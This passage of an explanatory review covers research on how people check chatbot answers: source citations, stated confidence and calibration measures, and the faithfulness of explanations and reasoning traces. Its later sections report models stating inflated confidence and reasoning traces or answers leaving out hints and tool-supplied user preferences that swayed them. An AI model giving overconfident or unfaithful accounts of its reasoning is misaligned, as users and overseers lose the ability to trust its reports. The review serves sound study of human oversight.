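Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The low trust may have come first, since someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. Ding and colleagues expected this, because they think of trust as a willingness to leave something unmonitored. Checking could also have lowered trust, perhaps because people discovered bad sources, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who would check, so this result doesn't establish that it did.

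Two other findings support that reading. People who had checked a random citation didn't trust the next answers any less, as they probably would have if they had just caught the chatbot citing an unrelated page. And in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI fact-checking, people who trusted the AI less made more use of the evidence behind its verdicts. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". To find out whether checking itself changes trust, researchers would have to ask a random half of the participants to check.

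### Full text, passages or an explanation

Trust ratings don't show whether people catch errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (March 2026) tested this more directly. They had an AI model extract details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about endangered animals. They asked 162 members of the US public to judge whether each detail was correct. The researchers had planted errors, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, so that on average 30% of the details were wrong.

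Each participant had one aid. A third could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a simple keyword search ranked most relevant to the answer. The rest read a language model's explanation of the answer and couldn't see the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
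| Answers accepted (about 70% were right) | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Judgements that were correct overall | 86% | 83% | 81% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30% of the answers were wrong.

Passages cut the time people took by more than a quarter, without any clear loss of accuracy. But they also led to some underreliance, with people rejecting about one right answer in six, perhaps when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it.

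People who were given explanations worked fastest but missed about six errors in ten. The overall scores in the last row of the table don't show this. They were so close across the three groups that the differences could be chance, because people who accept nearly every answer judge nearly all the correct ones correctly. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 70%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight, especially when errors are rare.

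The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out an error anyway. Explanations from a model instructed to look for errors might have helped participants more.

For simple facts such as a location, people were about equally accurate with explanations, three paragraphs of text, or the full article. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with explanations. They also did better than people with three paragraphs, but that lead was smaller and could be due to chance. It may still be real, because three paragraphs can easily leave out something that a summary depends on.

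Irons and colleagues excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open the supporting information. Their results therefore show how well people check when they look at the evidence, while Ding's experiment suggests that most people don't look unless asked. It is also risky to apply the exact figures to an office, because the errors were planted, the error rate was 30% and the participants were members of the public with little stake in the task.

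### When a reference helps people check

A reference is most useful when it shows the user the source's own words or data. The passages did this in Irons's study, and *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar benefit in data analysis. In that study, each citation opened a small window with the steps and results behind the claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the code, probably because the steps were easier to follow.

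Ordinary source links can also help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which sources were associated with less overreliance, while explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. This is compatible with the trust experiments, because a link can slightly raise average trust and still help the minority who open it to reject a wrong answer.

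When people judge an answer by whether it has a link, the link replaces checking. Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that naming sources raised trust in answers to factual or technical questions, while people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. Work questions are often factual, so a link may reassure office workers more easily than people asking for an opinion.

Making evidence easier to see doesn't ensure that people act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an answer about research papers with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't measurably change. Several did little editing because they were short of time. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, a worker with a deadline may well notice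 a weak reference and leave the sentence in.

Even a reader with plenty of time can't tell from a matching passage that the source is wrong. In Irons's study, an answer counted as right if it agreed with the article, so participants never had to question the article. The office manager who opens an outdated blog post will find the same four-week figure the chatbot gave her. She has to look up the current law to discover the mistake.

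## Experiments on stated confidence

Asking the chatbot how sure it is takes the office manager less time than looking up the current law. If it replies "95%", it has normally generated that figure in the same way as the rest of its text, without consulting any record of how often similar answers were right. She may still read the figure as a measured chance of being right. A weather forecaster's 95% chance of rain is closer to that, because people have compared many such forecasts with the weather. An assured tone can give the same impression without a number. A chatbot's stated figures could still be accurate, so researchers have tested them.

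### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers sometimes use "confidence" to mean the probability that a model computes for the words of its answer. Chat products rarely display this probability. Users can see the wording of the answer, such as "I think" or "definitely", and the percentage the model writes if they ask how sure it is. All three can differ for the same answer. For example, a model might compute a probability of 60% for "four weeks", give that answer without a hedge, and then write "95%" when a manager asks how sure it is.

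*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that 30 openly available models computed with the confidence scores they wrote. Across questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. One reason is that many models wrote nearly the same high score every time.

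The computed probability isn't a reliable gauge either. It measures how likely the words are, so "four weeks" gets a lower probability if the model could just as well have written "28 days". It also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five models had already given and changed only the prompt in front of them. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that originally produced the answers.

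### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

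$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \left| \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \right|$$

Here N is the total number of answers, n is the number in a bin, acc is the share of those that are right and conf is their average confidence. Suppose the manager's chatbot answers 100 questions and only ever states one of two confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
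|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points, or 0.08. The chatbot is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%, but the ECE does not measure the direction of the error.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. The chatbot got 74 answers right, so if it had written "74%" after every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the manager couldn't have used the figures to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random figures would score 0.5 on average, and figures that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would score 1. The chatbot in the table scores about 0.59, counting ties as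 half.

### How well recent models are calibrated

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person of a given sex who had already reached a given age would die, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% when the true chance was about 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated about 81% when it was 92%. At work, relying on such figures could lead someone to skip checks on difficult answers and waste time checking easy ones.

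Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the life-expectancy test, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the others. They also gave fewer round numbers. The other models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and some did so every time.

Some newer models are about as well calibrated as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. The only human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

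Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as one of the two best, scored worst, at 0.367. A worker who doesn't know which model version the company's chatbot runs on therefore can't tell how far to trust its stated confidence.

Even leading models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 102 questions about charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89%.

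Calibration also varies with the subject. In a test of logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an average calibration error of 0.12, and less than 0.01 for answers with its highest confidence rating. On the questions about particular cultures in *MSQA* (2026), GPT-5.2's error was 0.34, the lowest of any model tested. Most models in that test were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. Neither test covered employment law, but a question about one country's notice periods may well be more like the cultural questions than the proofs.

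### Whose answer it seems to be

The manager would normally ask for a percentage in the same conversation, right after the chatbot's answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that this inflates the figure. They showed six open models a question with an answer and asked each model how confident it was in that answer. They presented the same answer, word for word, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

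Models stated confidence percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. When they had to choose a label from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points. If the models were simply agreeing with the user, one would expect the opposite.

The researchers chose these answers themselves, inserting each of the four options in turn, so three out of four were wrong. Only one option could be right, so the models' confidence in all four should have added up to 100%. For answers presented as the model's own, it added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured it. For answers presented as the user's, the total was lower but still above 100%.

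Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting an answer as the user's when asking a model how confident it is in that answer. A worker could do this by pasting the answer into a new conversation, and would probably get a more realistic figure. But the model still wouldn't be checking the answer against an outside source, and its confidence tended to be lower for right answers as well as wrong ones. Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, asked ChatGPT about cases it had just supplied, which is when this bias is likely to be strongest.

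Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The chat versions of the six models had an ECE about 16 points higher than the versions before this training, based on their computed probabilities. Michael and colleagues suggest that the people who rate replies during training may prefer confident ones, which would partly explain the assured tone.

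### What people infer from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in January 2025) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right from its text, which is often all they have to go on. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants didn't see the probabilities the models had computed.

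In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated how often the models were right and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, about the same as the chatbot in the example above. The models' computed probabilities were fairly useful, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but that information didn't reach the readers. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, Steyvers calls the difference between the two scores a "discrimination gap".

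The overestimation may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions so that the models' computed probabilities ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied how sure the answer sounded and how long it was. People's estimates fell when the answer began with "I am somewhat sure" instead of "I am sure", and fell further when it began with "I am not sure". Trust also fell when Li and Aral highlighted uncertain statements.

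Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right from wrong. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations, most of them around 60 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words, a difference that could easily be chance. Here people did misread the signal, since they treated length as evidence when it carried none. (Later experiments examine how the content of an explanation persuades people.)

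Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the cases in which the wording happened to match the computed probability, such as when "I am not sure" came with a low probability. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that chatbots could help users by hedging when the probability is low. However, no participant used a chatbot that always did so, and people might start to ignore hedges they see every day.

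### Confident wording in four languages

Hedges also mean different things in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the beginning of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

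People relied on replies with strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more often. Models rarely hedge unless asked to, so most of what office workers read is plain statements like these.

People were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers use expressions like "I think" and "maybe" more routinely, so it is reasonable for them to discount these expressions. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but the extra hedging protected readers little because they gave the hedges less weight.

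To estimate the risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. They calculated these figures rather than observing people make errors. The rates of wrong answers came from a separate set of exam questions, and participants never saw complete answers, which might have looked suspicious.

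### Answers with and without a percentage

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested how seeing a model's stated confidence affects people's answers and their own confidence. Participants answered ten yes-or-no questions that required them to combine facts, and estimated how likely they were to be right. They could then revise both. One group got no help, another saw a model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the model's confidence in it as a percentage. The model was GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, chosen at random. The researchers analysed results from 1,161 people and used a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates.

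| What people saw | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 65% → 65% | 68% → 69% |
| Model's answer | 63% → 69% | 67% → 78% |
| Model's answer and percentage | 62% → 70% | 69% → 85% |

Compared with no help, the answer alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points and the answer with the percentage raised it by 7.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Overconfidence, the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 with the percentage, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the percentage therefore made people more confident in their answers but did not clearly improve their accuracy.

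### Misreading or a bad signal?

The percentages in this experiment did contain information. When a model stated more than 90%, it was right 77% to 80% of the time. When it stated less, it was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. A figure such as 85% still sounds high, and someone who took it at face value read it correctly but was misled because it overstated the model's accuracy. Answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% didn't make people more accurate, but they raised overconfidence by 13 to 16 points.

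On these questions, the three models stated about 92% confidence on average and were right about 70% of the time. People who saw the percentages ended up 85% confident, so they seem to have discounted them, but not by enough. To discount them correctly, they would have needed to know how often each model had been right at a given percentage, which the display didn't show.

Hedges were also a poor guide to accuracy in the multilingual study. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak or strong, and GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure. Readers who become more careful when they see "I think" are behaving sensibly, but with models like these, the extra care will often go to answers that need it no more than the others.

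Teaching people that a long answer isn't necessarily reliable could reduce the misreading that Steyvers and colleagues found, but it would do little when a model's stated confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 50%. For that problem, the developer has to improve the model, or the employer has to test the confidence figures on the firm's own tasks and tell staff how reliable they are.

### What better calibration would fix

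If the manager could rely on the percentages, she could decide more sensibly which answers to check. A check that reliably catches errors is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose each check takes €10 of her time. If a wrong notice period would cost the firm €2,000, she should check it even at 99% confidence, because the expected loss is €20. If a mistake in a catering order would cost €20 to fix, she should check only when confidence is below 50%. Better calibration would therefore make the most difference to decisions with moderate stakes, since the most serious ones need checking at almost any realistic level of confidence.

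It would also make people less likely to commit too much to an uncertain answer. Sun and colleagues show with a mathematical model that AI help can leave people worse off even when it makes their answers more accurate, if they decide how much money or effort to invest based on how sure they feel. A manager who is right 70% of the time but feels 85% sure may sign a contract that she would otherwise have sent to a lawyer.

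Even with perfect calibration, a user couldn't tell from the stated confidence alone which answers are wrong. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about ten will be wrong, but all 100 will have the same figure. Unless she has another way to tell them apart, she can either check all 100 or accept about ten errors. A model with a higher AUC would help by giving more of the wrong answers a low figure, so she would have fewer to check.

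People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged the models' answers better when the wording matched the computed probability, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Overall, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Office workers can look things up, so a reliable warning might help them more than it helped the participants.

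A single percentage is also hard to apply to a long answer. Sánchez describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of figures with invented claims, and argues that models should give evidence for each statement instead of a confidence score for the whole answer. The chatbot's reply to the manager might give the right number of weeks and then invent an exception for staff on probation. If the chatbot writes "90%" underneath, she can't tell which of the two statements it refers to.

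## Experiments on explanations and reasoning traces

A manager who can't tell which statement "90%" refers to might instead ask the chatbot how it reached its answer. It might reply that it found the statute, checked which employees it covers and applied the rule for long service. This is a self-explanation, a model's account of why it gave an answer or took an action. She may take it as a report of what happened, as she would from a colleague. But the chatbot can generate the same reply without having opened any statute.

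Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses were somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, some because the responses went step by step and others because they cited sources. Three participants, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

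### Text before the answer and text after it

Some models produce text called a reasoning trace before the final answer. The trace becomes part of the context, so it can influence the answer. Users of the best-known chatbots usually see only a summary of the trace.

An explanation that a user requests after getting an answer can't have influenced that answer. The model generates it from the conversation so far, much as it would generate a justification for someone else's answer. The explanation may still be accurate, but neither Schwartz in *Mata v. Avianca* nor Lemkin in the Replit incident could have told whether it was from the wording alone.

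Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They can't observe this directly, so they change the model's input and compare the effect on the answer with what the explanation mentions.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a suggestion from the user about which answer was right. If a model switched to the hinted answer, a faithful trace would mention the hint, because it had affected the answer. Between 40% and 90% of these traces did, depending on the model. In an earlier test that Young cites, the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Some newer models therefore mention hints much more often than those two did, but others don't.

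Reasoning traces mentioned hints based on the user's opinion only 54% of the time. Office workers give such hints whenever they write something like "it's four weeks, isn't it?"

A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87% of reasoning traces but only 29% of final answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave out most of what is in the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn that the hint mattered.

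At work, a model may be influenced by a document the user never mentioned. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. They added material that revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in emails, notes and other files that a tool returned. All 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to suit the user's views when the material came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap for only seven of them.

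The emails probably shaped the answer, though a missing statement doesn't prove it, because Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the added material. If an assistant reads a manager's inbox before recommending a supplier, the manager can't rely on the trace to show whether her boss's preference affected the recommendation.

### Which steps made a difference

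A trace can mention everything relevant and still mislead a reader about which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of each step by restarting small models 50 times from that point in the trace and counting how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change, but the second time it rose from about 52% to 94%, because the model had found a wrong sign in the position of a point.

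The two steps look equally important in the text. Other language models that read the traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. Training them for the task helped a lot with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with traces that ended in a right one.

Many steps made no difference because the model would probably have reached the answer without them. In 61% of the smallest model's responses with reasoning mode on, its chance of reaching the right answer was better than even from the first step to the last. A reader of such a trace sees only one of many routes to the same answer.

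In a related test, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*) showed reasoning traces for simple arithmetic problems to 80 people with university degrees. For each marked sentence, participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would have changed it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and experience with AI didn't help.

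One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence stated that each sprint is 60 metres. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that gave the distance. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model wrote something else next.

This is a strict test that office workers rarely need to pass. A filler phrase can change which sentence comes next without changing the solution, and the models solved all of these problems correctly. The result is good evidence against reading a trace as a record of cause and effect, but it provides little evidence about whether people can use a trace to find a mistake.

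### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful without describing every cause. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For instance, if a model predicts that an employee will leave and gives her low pay as the reason, it should be less likely to predict that a better-paid colleague will leave.

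The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases in areas such as health, business and ethics. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, first without and then with the explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

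If predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain would be 4 of the missing 20 points, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that isn't available from outside it.

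But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, which contradicts that principle.

The belief that a model reports its own process is therefore partly true, at least for yes-or-no judgements like these. The evidence is weaker for human readers, because Mayne and colleagues used language models to make the predictions.

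Users can also test what affected an answer by changing one detail and asking again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent do this systematically. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program and misstated the range of its random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

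The repetition matters because a single changed answer may be due to chance. Most office workers won't ask 30 times, but a few attempts in new conversations would be better evidence than the model's own account. Specialists don't have an easy alternative either. Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI model three tools for reading the internal activity of the models under test, and none made it better at predicting which changes would matter.

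### Five ways to present an answer

Most workers care more about whether a model's answer is right than about why the model gave it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge if an answer is right when they can't check it themselves. They gave people who had finished high school mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

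The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation with arguments for the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
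|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Traces and two-sided explanations led to the same overall accuracy in different ways. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw a trace accepted about 15 more right answers in every 100 and about the same number of wrong ones. Those who saw a two-sided explanation accepted about seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones.

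These differences are small for a study of this size. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rates for two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The largest difference in how often people accepted wrong answers is 11 points, between one-sided and two-sided explanations. The real uncertainty is greater because each person judged four wrong answers. Two-sided explanations are promising, but this experiment doesn't establish that they work.

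Participants rated whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the traces, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations after R1 had given its answers.

### False trust and the error rate

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

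$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

The paper states that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. By this formula, however, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%), compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 41.9% for traces.

The measure also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are right, and people accept a share *r* of right answers and *w* of wrong ones, then:

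$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-p)\,w}{(1-p)\,w + p\,r}$$

In the experiment, *p* was 50%. Many office tasks are easier than an entrance exam, and a current model might get 95% of the answers right. The next table applies the formula to such a model, on the assumption that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| What people saw | False trust, model right 50% of the time | False trust, model right 95% of the time | Correct judgements, model right 95% of the time |
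|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 4.5% | 60% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 3.7% | 74% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 3.9% | 65% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 4.0% | 72% |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 3.5% | 67% |
| *Accepting every answer unread* | 50.0% | 5.0% | 95% |

With the more accurate model, false trust falls below 5% in every condition, even though people are no better at spotting errors. Traces and two-sided explanations are also no longer tied. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong, and people would accept about 27 of those with traces and 23 with two-sided explanations. But they would also reject about 70 more right answers with two-sided explanations, which would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer were about 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

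The calculation shows that an employer can't use a result obtained at a 50% error rate to choose a display. It isn't a forecast for any office, because people would probably learn that the model is usually right and accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people with an AI whose predictions were fairly accurate. Explanations made them rely on the AI more but didn't make their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer of those who saw persuasive explanations did better than the AI, which suggests that they were less able to notice its mistakes. Persuasive explanations also made people slower.

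### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with an experiment on 308 US adults. Each answered eight factual yes-or-no questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and varied whether each response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

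| What the response included | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made participants rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, as an aid to checking should. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%, which undid most of the sources' benefit for those answers.

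Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source, so any help they got from the sources came without opening them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and relevant, unlike many of the links in the audits by Seo and colleagues.

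Participants often agreed with wrong answers partly because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. People asking about their own field would probably accept fewer wrong answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the lower agreement.

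Every participant could have used those numbers to reject the answer, because 213 million is about half of 430 million. One participant did this calculation. But a rate of 70% means that most people still accepted answers that the accompanying explanations contradicted.

### Which errors readers find

People may miss fewer errors if they are asked to look for them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The model GPT-4V wrote the reasoning for each judgement, and the researchers either left it intact or added one kind of flaw. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

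| Flaw in the reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Missing step or premise | 39% |
| Contradiction | 69% |
| Invented detail | 66% |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. This weakness is serious because omissions were also the most common flaw in the unaltered model reasoning that Park and colleagues examined. The manager could read a sound argument for a four-week notice period and never learn that the statute has an exception for staff on probation.

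When the reasoning contained confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious", the odds that someone reported an error were about 40% lower than with neutral wording. Trust in the system and agreement with its verdict stayed about the same, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

Park and colleagues conclude that trust is disconnected from scrutiny. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, since average trust fell from 3.2 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale when the reasoning contained an invented detail. People seem to have trusted the system less when they noticed a fault, and they noticed some faults much more often than others. These results also may not apply to a question about notice periods, because moral questions have no set of correct answers to check against.

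The format of the reasoning may also affect how well people catch errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats and planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Their 50 participants found the faulty step in 95% of the flawed solutions that simply went step by step, and in 57% of those that first set out a plan and then carried it out. They wrongly reported an error in 8% of the correct step-by-step solutions and 19% of the correct solutions that began with a plan.

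Slightly more people still preferred the planned format overall (13 to 11). The comparison of error rates is also weak. Each participant looked for errors in one problem, so each format received about 50 judgements, split between correct and flawed solutions. False alarm rates of 8% and 19% could mean about two people and five. The evidence that the plain format succeeded at showing where an error lies is stronger.

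People found a faulty step here far more often than they identified an influential one in Levy's test. The tasks differ in many ways, but the gap makes sense because people can check whether 3 × 60 equals 180 with arithmetic alone, while they need knowledge of the model to tell whether that line affected the next one. A trace can therefore help people find mistakes even when it is a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

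### Good arguments for false claims

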